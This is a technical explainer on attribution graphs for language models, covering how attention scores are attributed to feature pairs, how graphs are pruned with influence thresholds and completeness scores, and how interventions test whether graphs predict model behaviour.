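In the same experiment, Kamath and colleagues needed to change fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect when they froze the attention patterns of all the others. They suspect that later heads otherwise compensate by attending to "Sally" themselves, as in the hydra effect described by McGrath and colleagues. Freezing attention during an intervention can therefore exaggerate an effect, as well as hide one that runs through attention.

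The heads recognized "Sally" as an aunt's name because earlier heads had copied information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally". In those earlier heads, "first name" features on the query side interacted with features for a title before a name on the key side. In a longer prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue", two interactions contributed separately to the score for "Sue". One was between a "Mary" feature and a "token after Mary" feature, and the other was between features for names of aunts and uncles. The features in one pair did not interact strongly with those in the other. Kamath and colleagues call even this picture a dramatic oversimplification, since several other interactions also contributed.

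On the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads attended to "correct answer" features. Part of the attention score came from a constant bias on the query side, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and more strongly when a multiple-choice answer is needed. Kamath and colleagues tested this mechanism by weakening the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to option A or C, and report that the results supported it. The mechanism explains how the model found the letter once it had marked 1945 as correct, but the researchers could not fully trace how the model marked it, because error nodes hid the inputs from the words of the question.

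The method also supported an earlier guess about opposites. Haiku completes a French sentence asking for the opposite of "petit" (small) with "grand" (large). The original graph showed edges from "small" features to "large" features but not why the meaning was reversed. The new analysis traced these edges to a few attention heads whose scores depended on "opposite" features on the query side. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed those features, the model began to predict synonyms of "petit" instead.

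The missing information can decide an answer, as a yes-or-no question shows most clearly. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, and "No" when the question says red. In both cases, the graph traces the answer back to features on the word "banana", and the small differences between these features don't explain the different answers. The answer depends on which heads carry the information. What Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads attend to "banana" when the color fits, and discordance heads attend to it when the color doesn't fit. Features for yellow and banana together raise the scores of the concordance heads and lower those of the discordance heads, while features for red and banana do the reverse.

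Changing one "red" and one "yellow" feature in the queries of these heads was enough to turn the answer from "Yes" to "No". The concordance heads then attended less to "banana" and the discordance heads attended more. Scaling up the output of a single head of either kind could also flip the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" through concordance heads took a stronger intervention than turning "Yes" into "No" through discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues speculate that a statement has to pass several checks to count as correct, but failing one is enough for it to count as incorrect.

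The same heads also responded to whether sums such as 18 + 5 = 23 were correct. Kamath and colleagues did not find clear evidence in either case that the model first works out the right answer and then compares it with the stated one. A researcher with only the frozen graph could not examine this question, because the comparison happens in the attention scores. These examples are all individual prompts in one model, so they don't show how often attention scores determine an answer.

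### Reducing the number of pairs

If only a few feature pairs matter, training can find them in advance. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* describes a method that learns features for the queries and keys, along with a mask that multiplies the table of interactions between those features. Training rewards a close match to the model's real attention pattern and penalizes mask entries that aren't near zero. The resulting table is very sparse and contains the pairs needed to reproduce the attention pattern.

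In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe a stricter version called QK diagonalization. The first query feature can interact only with the first key feature, the second only with the second, and so on. With 1,000 features on each side, this leaves 1,000 possible interactions instead of a million. The features have to be trained to fit this arrangement, and the paper presents the idea as work in progress.

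Another approach is to train the model further so that its heads attend to fewer positions. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) does this and compares the resulting model's graphs with those of ordinary GPT-2. In ten pruned graphs, the sparse model needed on average 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90 per cent of the attribution. In one example, five heads accounted for 80 per cent, compared with more than forty in the original model. When only a few heads carry an edge, their scores are easier to examine, but the graph still doesn't explain those scores. The graphs also describe the retrained model, which may do the same task differently from the original.

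### Working without a replacement model

The name task in GPT-2 small is a good test for these methods because researchers know that its S-Inhibition heads work by changing where later heads attend. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) splits each head's query, key, value and output weights into simpler components. It examines head 11.10, which attends to the correct name but makes the model less likely to output it. The largest inputs to the head's important query components came from the output of head 8.6, one of the S-Inhibition heads, and removing the components that contributed most to head 11.10's attention scores shifted its attention. A graph with frozen attention lacks this kind of link. Some of the components have very broad meanings, such as "names", and a component specific to "Mary" or "John" would explain more. The analysis also doesn't cover sentences with three unrelated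 names, which Wang and colleagues used for their contrast prompts.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* introduces ACC++, which searches for the low-dimensional parts of the residual stream that cause a head to attend from one token to another. It needs only one forward pass and no patching. It also needs no trained replacement model, so it avoids the errors that trained features introduce.

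### Replacing the attention layers

Transcoders replace MLP layers with sparse features, and several groups have tried to do the same for attention. Jermyn and colleagues trained a layer with many simple heads to imitate an attention layer of the original model. Some of the new heads were interpretable, and some appeared to perform induction, but the results were messy. The researchers couldn't solve some training problems, and concluded that the approach could probably work but wouldn't be easy.

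They had more success with multi-token transcoders, whose features can move information between positions. Each feature uses a weighted combination of the original heads' attention patterns. In an 18-layer model, they trained versions with 100,000 features, many of which had clear patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s. When they limited each feature to a single head, they needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. This suggests the model often spreads one attention behaviour over several heads, so the QK attributions of a single head may show only part of it. But because these features inherit their attention patterns from the original model, they can't explain how the patterns arise.

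Jermyn and colleagues also added sparse autoencoder features for the outputs of attention layers to their attribution graphs. This helped locate the layer and position of each attention step, but less than they had hoped, because the new features often resembled features already in the graph. They ask readers to treat all these results as preliminary.

Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) replaces an attention layer with many small heads, each of which writes in a single direction and only a few of which are active at a time. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) combined Lorsa with transcoders in a two-layer model, so that both its attention and MLP layers consisted of sparse units. The resulting graph showed the induction circuit clearly. It showed little else of interest, which the paper attributes to the small model's limited abilities.

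OpenMOSS, the Fudan University team behind Lorsa, has since applied the combination to larger models. According to its *Llamascopium* release notes, in February 2026 the team introduced "complete replacement models", which use transcoders for the MLP layers and Lorsa for attention. In April, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that anyone could generate attribution graphs of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, on the website Neuronpedia.

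These graphs combine both repairs. Attention features appear as nodes, so a path from one word to another passes through a visible step. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* explains that selecting one of these nodes shows the query and key features that contributed most to its attention score, both individually and in pairs. The user can therefore investigate why the head attended to a word without first working out which of the original heads to examine.

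The announcements don't report how accurately the combined model reproduces Qwen3-1.7B, how much of a typical graph consists of error nodes, or how much computation a graph takes. These figures matter because replacing attention adds reconstruction error to that of the transcoders, which is why Kamath and colleagues decided against it.

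## How is a graph pruned, and what does the 80 per cent threshold measure?

Pruning removes nodes and edges from a graph that has already been built, whereas freezing attention leaves causes out of the graph from the start. With the default settings of Ameisen and colleagues, pruning usually cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers pick out the interesting parts by hand.

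### Adding up the paths

Pruning needs a measure of importance that includes indirect effects, because many features reach the answer only through later features. Ameisen and colleagues use a measure called influence, which they compute from the edges alone, without running the model again:

1. Arrange the edge weights in a matrix A, with a row for each target node and a column for each source node.
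2. Replace every weight with its absolute value.
3. Divide each row by its sum, so that the inputs to each node add up to 1.
4. Multiply the weights along each path to get its strength, and add up the strengths of all paths between each pair of nodes.
5. For each node, multiply its total path strength to each output token by the probability of that token, and add up the results.

In the earlier acronym example, the target feature had edges of 2.0 from "Digital", −1.2 from a feature at the end of the prompt and 0.9 from an error node. The absolute values add up to 4.1, so the normalized weights are 0.49, 0.29 and 0.22. Removing "Digital" alone would lower the target's pre-activation from 1.7 to −0.3, yet it counts as slightly less than half of the input.

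Matrix multiplication does the adding up in step 4. The entries of A² are the total strengths of all two-step paths, those of A³ cover three-step paths, and so on:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Here I is the identity matrix, and the short form on the right is the matrix version of x + x² + x³ + … = 1/(1 − x) − 1. The series always ends, because edges run only from earlier layers to later ones and no path can be longer than the number of layers plus one. The row of B that belongs to an output token contains the influence of every node on that token. (The published pseudocode multiplies B by the probabilities from the wrong side, which would give every node an influence of zero. The description in the text is correct.)

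The probabilities in step 5 give more weight to nodes that act on likely tokens. If a feature suppresses a rival answer, lowering its probability from 0.6 to 0.01, the feature's influence through that rival cannot exceed 0.01, because the rival is weighted by its probability after the suppression. The rival may not even be in the graph. The circuit-tracer library of Hanna and colleagues traces back from the ten most likely tokens, or from fewer if those cover 95 per cent of the probability. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.96, the library traces back from that token alone. Users can avoid this by tracing back from the difference between two logits.

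### A worked example

Suppose the answer's logit receives +3 from a feature F1 and −1 from a feature F2. F1 gets half of its input from each of two words in the prompt, U and V, and F2 gets all of its input from V. The graph has no error nodes and only one output token, whose probability is close to 1.

The normalized inputs to the logit are 0.75 from F1 and 0.25 from F2. U reaches the logit only through F1, so its influence is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. V has a path through F1 with the same weight and another through F2, so its influence is 0.375 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625. The table ranks the nodes by influence and gives each node's signed effect, which is the change it makes to the logit if both features respond linearly.

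| Node | Influence | Cumulative share of the total | Signed effect on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.75 | 37.5% | +3 |
| V | 0.625 | 68.75% | +0.5 |
| U | 0.375 | 87.5% | +1.5 |
| F2 | 0.25 | 100% | −1 |

The published rule keeps nodes in ranked order as long as their cumulative share does not exceed the threshold. At 80 per cent, it keeps F1 and V, because adding U would bring the share to 87.5 per cent. The pruned graph is a single chain from V to F1 to the logit.

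That chain misrepresents the full graph. It shows V adding 1.5 to the logit through F1 but omits the route through F2, which subtracts 1, so V's net effect is only +0.5. U has three times that effect, but the rule removes it because V's influence score adds the sizes of its two routes and ignores their opposite signs. The only edge left into the logit is +3, although the logit's inputs in the full graph add up to +2.

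Ranking by signed effects would instead put V last, even though it takes part in two strong routes, because those routes partly cancel. The same kind of cancellation leads gradient estimates to miss important neurons, as earlier sections described. Taking absolute values keeps V in the graph but discards the direction of its effect. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero as an alternative. In this example, that would leave F2 with no influence, so the ranking would ignore inhibition.

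### Pruning the edges

The algorithm then normalizes the weights again, using only the edges between the remaining nodes, and recomputes the influences. The score of an edge is its normalized weight multiplied by the influence of its target. Output tokens have no influence because nothing follows them, so the algorithm uses their probabilities instead. It keeps the highest-scoring edges that together account for 98 per cent of the total score.

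In the example, only the edges from V to F1 and from F1 to the logit remain after node pruning, and both survive edge pruning. Because the algorithm has normalized the weights again, V now accounts for 100 per cent of F1's input instead of 50 per cent. The 98 per cent is therefore a share of what remained after node pruning, excluding anything lost with U and F2.

Most of the 500-fold reduction in edges probably comes from removing nodes. If the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, a tenfold cut in nodes leaves about one edge in a hundred, and edge pruning only has to remove four fifths of those.

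### Which nodes are exempt?

The pseudocode of Ameisen and colleagues does not exempt any type of node from pruning. Taken literally, it would delete the output token that the graph is meant to explain, because that token has zero influence and so ranks last. The next step, which prunes edges, needs the output tokens, so a working implementation has to keep them.

The pseudocode ranks prompt tokens and error nodes together with features when choosing which nodes to keep. A tool that always kept prompt tokens would restore U in the example, but F2 would still be missing. Mazur and colleagues exempt error nodes from pruning in DifFRACT, their method for image generators. If pruning removes an error node, the graph doesn't show that anything is missing.

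### What is the 80 per cent a share of?

The influences in the example add up to 2.0, although the logit's normalized inputs add up to 1. The total is larger because it includes the influence of both F1 and the words that feed F1. The 80 per cent threshold is a share of this total.

Influence can be pictured with a random walk that starts at the output token and repeatedly steps back to one of the current node's inputs, choosing each input with a probability equal to its normalized weight. The walk ends at a prompt token or an error node, since neither has inputs. A node's influence is the probability that the walk visits it, and the total influence is the average number of steps. In the example, every walk takes two steps.

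The threshold therefore sets the average share of visited nodes that stay in the graph, rather than the share of whole paths that survive. F1 and V have 68.75 per cent of the influence, but a walk stays within the pruned graph only if it goes to F1 and then to V, which has a probability of 0.75 × 0.5 = 37.5 per cent. The gap grows with longer paths. If each node on a four-step path had an independent 80 per cent chance of surviving, only 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent, of these paths would survive.

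The 80 per cent threshold isn't a share of the logit, since F1 alone contributes +3 to a logit of +2, which is 150 per cent. It also doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour the pruned graph would reproduce, because computing it involves no intervention or further run of the model.

Ameisen and colleagues write in their main text that default pruning reduces the behaviour explained by only 20 per cent. In the appendix, they say more cautiously that the thresholds correspond very roughly to the percentage of total influence lost. They also call the thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to preserve important paths while keeping the graphs small enough to interpret.

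### Replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence runs through features and tokens rather than error nodes. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, define them formally, following Ameisen and colleagues:

- The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that starts at prompt tokens and not at error nodes. In terms of the random walk, it is the probability that the walk ends at a prompt token.
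- The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from features and prompt tokens. Nodes count in proportion to their influence, and the output token has a weight of 1. It is the proportion of all steps in the walk that don't land on an error node.

The replacement score is stricter, because a single error node anywhere on a path disqualifies the whole path, while completeness gives credit for the steps before it. Since a walk ends as soon as it reaches an error node, it can meet at most one. This links the scores:

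1 − replacement = (1 − completeness) × average number of steps

The 18-layer model completes the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". On this prompt, the cross-layer transcoder has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Single-layer transcoders have a similar completeness score, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. The formula gives an average path length of about 2.0 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 2.9 with single-layer ones. Each step is about equally likely to land on an error node with either kind of transcoder, but longer paths have more steps on which this can happen.

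Ameisen and colleagues score a pruned graph by treating the removed nodes as errors. In the worked example, the logit gets 0.75 of its input from the nodes that remain, and F1 gets 0.5. Pruning lowers the completeness score from 1 to (1 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.75) = 0.64, and the replacement score from 1 to 0.375.

The completeness score and the number of nodes change with the threshold, for example in the graph for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model should complete with "SG".

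| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 removes 181 nodes, which together have about 15 per cent of the influence, or less than 0.1 per cent each on average. The 55 remaining nodes average about 1.5 per cent each. Removing the 181 nodes lowers completeness by 0.17, and removing another 28 lowers it by 0.12. The loss per node grows steadily, so these figures don't show a natural place to stop. A reader who sees only the default graph can't tell whether the 181 removed nodes would have changed the explanation.

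### Scores for open transcoders

Anyone can now compute these scores for models with openly available transcoders. Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. On the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is', their GPT-2 graph has a replacement score of 0.77.

Zhuo and colleagues trained four kinds of cross-layer transcoder for Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model. They averaged the scores over 100 prompts on which the model predicts the next token correctly but not with near certainty, excluding common tokens and tokens already in the prompt. Completeness ranged from 0.889 to 0.902 and replacement from 0.577 to 0.617. The models and prompts differ too much from those of Draye and colleagues for a direct comparison. In both studies, though, the scores imply an average path of about four steps, so an error rate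 of about 10 per cent per step is enough to lower the replacement score to about 0.6.

A less accurate transcoder can get a higher replacement score. Of the four kinds, the one with the JumpReLU activation function left the most variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, 32 per cent, but had the second-highest replacement score, 0.589. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its 452 active features per token, compared with 360 or fewer for the others, which gave the graph more routes through features. The extra features also make the graph bigger, so it needs more pruning before anyone can read it.

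Neither score counts influence that acts through changes in attention patterns, because those patterns are frozen. A graph like the one for Aunt Sally could therefore have a completeness score of 1 without explaining why the heads attended to "Sally".

### Features that are never traced

Pruning starts from a full graph. Building one for a long prompt takes a lot of computation, so Ameisen and colleagues sometimes build the graph adaptively instead. They trace back from the output tokens, estimate which features have the most influence, trace back from those, and repeat until they reach a set number of features. Features they haven't traced yet count as errors.

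The estimates can be too low but not too high, because tracing another feature can reveal more paths but can't remove any. In the worked example, if the budget covers only the output token and one feature, the algorithm traces back from F1, which has more influence than F2, and finds an influence of 0.375 each for U and V. It never computes the edge from V to F2, so V's influence stays at 0.375 instead of 0.625, and U and V appear equally important. A word that worked mainly through many minor features would look much less important than it is.

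Raising the pruning threshold afterwards can bring back F2 as a node with an effect of −1 on the logit, but F2 will have no inputs. The graph won't show that V activated F2 unless more backward passes are run.

One release of the circuit-tracer package by Hanna and colleagues traces at most 7,500 features by default. Most of the transcoders that Zhuo and colleagues trained have 360 active features per token, so they would reach this limit after 21 tokens. For longer prompts, the choice of which features to trace can matter as much as the pruning threshold.

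Mazur and colleagues have a harder problem because an image contains 1,024 positions, each with its own active features. They allow 1,000 backward passes per graph, which take about 40 minutes on one high-end GPU, and ignore sources whose contributions are below a minimum size. They collect edges from untraced features in separate "truncation-error" nodes, which distinguishes untraced causes from causes that the transcoder failed to reconstruct.

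They also combine all the positions at which a feature is active into one node before pruning, which makes the graph about ten times smaller. But opposite effects at different positions can then cancel. For example, a feature that contributes +2 to the target at one position and −2 at another gets a combined edge of 0.

### Thresholds in later tools

Later tools mostly copied the 80 and 98 per cent thresholds, but they don't all apply them to the same thing. The circuit-tracer package uses both as defaults, though the example code in the paper by Hanna and colleagues sets the edge threshold to 95 per cent. Users can change the amount of pruning in the interface.

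In DifFRACT, Mazur and colleagues rank the nodes for text and for the image separately and keep 80 per cent of the influence in each group. With a single ranking, a group with little influence could disappear. They also keep the node that takes the total past the threshold, so their rule would have kept U in the worked example. Pruning cut the number of nodes by a factor of 2.4 and edges by a factor of 10. These reductions are far smaller than those of Ameisen and colleagues, probably because the limit on backward passes and the merging of positions had already made the graphs much smaller. Pruning raised their measure of the relative error by about 4 percentage points.

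Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *SCAN*, use attribution graphs to choose which features to change when editing a fact that a model has learned. They compute the same matrix B but apply the cumulative threshold separately for each target node. They rank the nodes that influence the target, keep the highest-ranked ones until their combined share reaches the threshold, and discard the edges from the rest. They then remove any node that no longer feeds another node. Ranking each target's inputs separately protects the main inputs of minor features, whose edges could all fall below the cutoff in a single ranking of the whole graph.

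It would not keep F2 in the graph, however, because F1, V and U together account for 87.5 per cent of the influence on the logit. A threshold of 80 per cent therefore discards the edge from F2, leaving F2 with no outgoing edge. The pseudocode of Ameisen and colleagues has no counterpart to the last clean-up step. Their rule can keep a word with a large total influence but delete all the features that carry its effect, if each has little influence. The word then stays in the graph with no path to the answer.

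| Method | What it ranks | Nodes | Edges | Limit on tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | All nodes together | 80% | 98% | Optional |
| circuit-tracer package | All nodes together | 80% by default | 98% by default | 7,500 features by default |
| DifFRACT | Text and image nodes separately, without error nodes | 80% | 98% | 1,000 backward passes |
| SCAN | Inputs to each target node separately | Removes nodes that feed nothing | Cumulative threshold for each target | None described |

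Pruning can also affect general claims about where in a prompt a model does its processing. Liu and colleagues counted the positions of the nodes in their graphs for 1,000 facts in Gemma2-2B and Qwen3-8B. About half were at the last token, and more than 75 per cent were at either that token or the last token of the subject. These are shares of the nodes that survived pruning. If many weak nodes were spread over the other positions, a higher threshold would keep more of them, and the nodes would look less concentrated.

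### Choosing supernodes by hand

Published diagrams are usually much smaller than the pruned graphs, because researchers select some of the nodes and merge them into groups called supernodes. In the acronym example, three features on "Digital" respond to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter, D, matters for the acronym, and the three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues merge them into one supernode.

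The researchers group features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar tokens or have similar edges, depending on the claim they want to illustrate. They generally want the features in a group to promote each other and to push later nodes in the same direction. They tried to automate the grouping by clustering, but no method could produce all the groups they needed. Some groups include features that also respond to unrelated things. For example, the Michael Jordan group in one graph contains a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan".

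To calculate the strength of an arrow between two supernodes, Ameisen and colleagues first add up the shares of each target feature's input that come from the source group. They then average these sums, giving less weight to target features that receive much of their input from their own group. Suppose one target feature gets 0.4 of its input from the source group and nothing from its own group, and another gets 0.1 from the source group and half of its input from its own. The arrow has a strength of (1 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) / 1.5 = 0.3, and the diagram no longer shows that the first feature depends on the source group four times as much as the second.

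Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure whether these selections are sufficient to explain the answer. They often leave out nodes that are necessary but uninteresting, such as the "math problem" features mentioned earlier, and counting everything outside the selection as an error, as they do for pruned graphs, would penalize this. They suggest comparing graphs for a family of related prompts and leaving out the features that all the graphs share. This would replace personal judgement with a rule, and someone could then calculate how much influence the rule discards.

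*Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* also cites an estimate that an experienced user needs about two hours per prompt to select and group features. The post proposes testing each feature against a set of candidate concepts and grouping features by how they respond, so that other researchers could reproduce the groups. This would make the groups less subjective, but it wouldn't recover features that pruning had already removed.

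## Do attribution graphs predict what interventions do?

An attribution graph predicts that changing a feature with strong paths to the answer will change the original model's answer, and that changing the source of an edge will change its target. Influence, completeness and replacement scores don't test these predictions, because researchers compute them from the graph alone. Ameisen and colleagues therefore tested their graphs with interventions on single features, groups of features and the replacement model as a whole. Other groups have since asked the harder question of whether the parts missing from a graph matter.

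### Changing a feature that writes to many layers

Changing a cross-layer feature by altering what it writes at each layer as the model runs can count the same effect twice. Suppose a feature writes 2 at layer 2 and 2 at layer 3, and the real layer-3 MLP adds its 2 only because it reads the 2 from layer 2. Removing the 2 at layer 2 already stops the layer-3 MLP from adding its 2, so the total falls by 4. If the experimenter also subtracts 2 at layer 3, the total falls by 6.

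Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a procedure that they call constrained patching:

1. Choose a range of layers in which to change the feature.
2. For each layer in the range, take the MLP output recorded on the unchanged prompt and add the change in what the feature writes there.
3. Hold the MLP outputs in the range at these new values and the attention patterns at their recorded values, and let the later layers recompute the rest.

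The result depends on where the range ends. A short range changes only part of what the feature writes, while a long range prevents the features inside it from responding. A range that covered every layer would leave no response to measure. In the acronym example, the "Analytics" features act mostly through features such as "say DAG", which are in layer 13 and later. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect on the answer to level off as the end of the range approached layer 13 and to shrink after that.

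### Ablating every feature on 20 prompts

In their broadest test of single features, they ablated every feature in turn on 20 prompts by setting its activation to zero. They used KL divergence to measure how much each ablation changed the model's output probabilities, and compared this with three predictors: the feature's activation, its direct edge to the output, and its influence, which also counts indirect paths. Influence predicted the effect best, followed by direct edges and then activation.

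These correlations use logarithmic scales, where the difference between effects of 0.0001 and 0.01 counts as much as the difference between 0.01 and 1. A good correlation therefore shows that influence separates weak features from strong ones over a wide range, but not that it ranks the few strongest features correctly.

The same team also tested the connections between features. They ablated each feature over three layers, starting at its own, and measured the relative change in every later feature's activation. The Spearman correlation between these changes and the graph's influence scores was 0.72. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings and is 1 when they agree completely. If the two quantities followed a joint normal distribution, a value of 0.72 would mean that the graph correctly orders about three in four pairs of connections by the size of their real effects.

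In scatter plots for three prompts, relatively few connections had high influence but no real effect, or low influence but a large real effect. Pruning would delete the second kind, which are false negatives. But a prompt with a few thousand active features has millions of possible connections, so even a small share of false negatives can be many connections.

The 0.72 also doesn't measure whether the graphs get the signs of effects right. Influence is computed from absolute edge weights, so Ameisen and colleagues also took the absolute value of the measured changes. If a graph showed one feature promoting another but the real effect was suppression, the pair would still count as a success in this test.

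### What a confirmed edge proves

Some of the agreement between graphs and interventions is built into the method. An edge measures how much a source feature's output adds to a target's input when attention is fixed, and the experiment changes that output while holding attention fixed. Ameisen and colleagues point out that such experiments are nearly guaranteed to confirm direct edges, and certain to when the intervention's layer range ends at the layer where the target reads its input.

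Suppose a graph shows that feature A excites B, B excites C, and C raises the probability of a word. Turning A down lowers B almost automatically, so the more informative test is whether C and the word's probability also fall. The 0.72 figure combines direct and indirect connections, so it probably overstates how well the graphs predict effects that take several steps.

The case studies tested longer chains. On the acronym prompt, suppressing the features for "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "say DA_" features. On a prompt about which sport Michael Jordan plays, suppressing either the "Michael Jordan" features or the "sport" features greatly changed the answer but had much less effect on the other group. This fits a graph in which the two groups contribute to the answer along separate paths.

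For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When the experimenters suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path weakened, the size estimate survived, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. The 8 could come from adding 9 to 9, as if the remaining 9 had replaced the missing 6. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91. These results support separate paths but not this explanation of how the last digit changes.

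The experimenters often had to set features far below zero to change the answer. In the acronym experiments, they set each feature to the negative of its original value. Suppressing "say _A" this way had only a minor effect on the answer, and a clear effect appeared at −5 times the original value. At that strength, a feature with an activation of 4 is set to −20, a change six times as large as ablation makes. Transcoder features never take negative values on their own, so this result shows that the direction matters to the answer, but not how much the feature contributed at its normal strength. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their experiments capture only part of each mechanism, so stronger interventions are needed to make up for the rest.

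They also chose, for each group of features, the layer range with the largest effect on the answer. Finding a predicted effect after searching many ranges is weaker evidence than finding it in a range fixed in advance. Ameisen and colleagues call this validation very coarse. It mostly checks whether groups of features push in the predicted direction, while a graph gives a numerical prediction for every pair of features.

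### Errors that grow from layer to layer

They also compared how the local replacement model and the original model respond to the same disturbance, without first choosing a path to test. They disturbed a single token position by adding a random direction, adding a feature's encoder vector, or changing an earlier feature. They held attention fixed in both models and measured how each later layer's activations changed. The two models match exactly when there is no disturbance, so any difference comes from how they respond to it.

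One layer after the intervention, the cosine similarity between the replacement model's response and the real model's was about 0.8, and the normalized squared error was about 0.4. A cosine similarity of 1 means that the two changes point in the same direction, and 0 means that their directions are unrelated. For the 18-layer model, the cosine similarity one layer later was between about 0.6 and 0.8. If the error is relative to the squared length of the real change, a cosine similarity of 0.8 alone produces an error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. In that case, the replacement model gets the size of the response about right at this layer, and most of the error is in the direction.

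Predictions of both the direction and the size of an intervention's effect get worse in layers further from the intervention. The direction drifts gradually, while the size can become very inaccurate. The largest transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs most accurately, but they were slightly worse at predicting the direction and clearly worse at predicting the size. Low reconstruction error is therefore a poor guide to how a replacement model responds to interventions. Single-layer transcoders gave similar results for direction, though the errors of the largest ones grew slightly faster after several layers.

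Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that these results seem at odds with their successful case studies. Much of the gap probably arises because the case studies use an easier test. They check whether a strong push on a group of features moves a few chosen quantities in the expected direction, whereas the comparison of whole models checks the direction and size of the entire response.

The decay also affects short paths. With cross-layer transcoders, a single edge can connect an early layer to the answer, but in the real model every layer in between can respond when the source changes. The graph is therefore more trustworthy for effects a few layers away than for effects across the whole network, even when both appear as a single edge.

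### Testing graphs of an image generator

Mazur and colleagues tested graphs of image generators in a way that avoids two of these problems. They multiplied a feature's activation by a chosen factor at every position, and usually at every generation step, then let the rest of the model run as usual, so attention could respond to the change. The final image also depends on 38 later blocks that the graphs don't cover.

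In ten of the experiments, which used sets of prompts, people judged pairs of images with the same random seed, one with the intervention and one without. The annotators chose from a fixed list of answers and didn't know which condition they were looking at. Five of these experiments had three annotators, who agreed well (Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.71 and 0.80). The other five experiments had only one annotator.

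One of these experiments tried to correct a color prior, a model's tendency to give an object its usual color whatever the prompt asks for. Changing features chosen from the graph corrected the color more often than changing the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than changing the same number of features chosen because they were active together with the target. This second comparison shows that the graph adds information beyond a list of active features, which a successful intervention without such a baseline can't show.

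The evidence still comes from selected cases. Mazur and colleagues inspected roughly 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs to find their examples. They kept the graphs that suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the intervention later worked, and didn't test the rest. The experiments therefore show that some graphs lead to useful interventions, but not how often graphs are right.

### When ablating one feature changes nothing

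All these tests use the effects of interventions as the ground truth for a graph. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, found that the effect of ablating one feature can be a poor guide to which features a circuit needs. They used cross-layer transcoders for Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B on name sentences and on completing descriptions of arguments in Python code. For each prompt, they ranked the active features and kept only the top K. They then measured the KL divergence between the outputs of this reduced replacement model and the original model at the last token.

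The gradient ranking used attribution patching to estimate each feature's effect, summed over all the places where the feature writes. The ablation ranking used the measured effect of replacing each feature individually. Each table cell gives the KL divergence for the gradient ranking and then for the ablation ranking, and lower is better.

| Model and task | 50 features | 100 features | 200 features |
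|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, names | 1.33 / 1.26 | 1.13 / 1.24 | 0.85 / 1.22 |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 0.91 / 0.81 | 0.74 / 0.77 | 0.52 / 0.76 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Python | 0.78 / 0.78 | 0.69 / 0.76 | 0.53 / 0.76 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Python | 0.41 / 0.40 | 0.36 / 0.40 | 0.30 / 0.39 |

With 50 features, the ablation ranking was as good as the gradient ranking or slightly better. With more features it hardly improved, while the gradient ranking kept finding useful ones. According to Chen and colleagues, this is because ablating a single feature usually had no effect. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B had a non-zero effect. Both models had thousands of active features, since a random selection needed about 4,000 to do as well as the gradient's best 100. The ablation ranking therefore becomes almost random past about 200 features.

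This doesn't fully explain the table. In Llama-3.2-1B, increasing the circuit from 50 to 200 features lowered the KL divergence on names only from 1.26 to 1.22, although about 255 features had measurable effects. The circuit apparently lacked features other than those that ablation ranked between 50th and 200th.

Chen and colleagues attribute the zeros to redundant features and to other parts of the model that compensate. Some of the redundancy may come from the transcoder itself. In the acronym example, three features respond to "Digital", and deleting one leaves the other two. The original model may have a single mechanism that the transcoder splits into three features. Compensation would rarely cancel an effect exactly, so some of the zeros are probably effects too small to detect. Others probably come from features that have the same activation on both prompts, so the replacement changes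 nothing.

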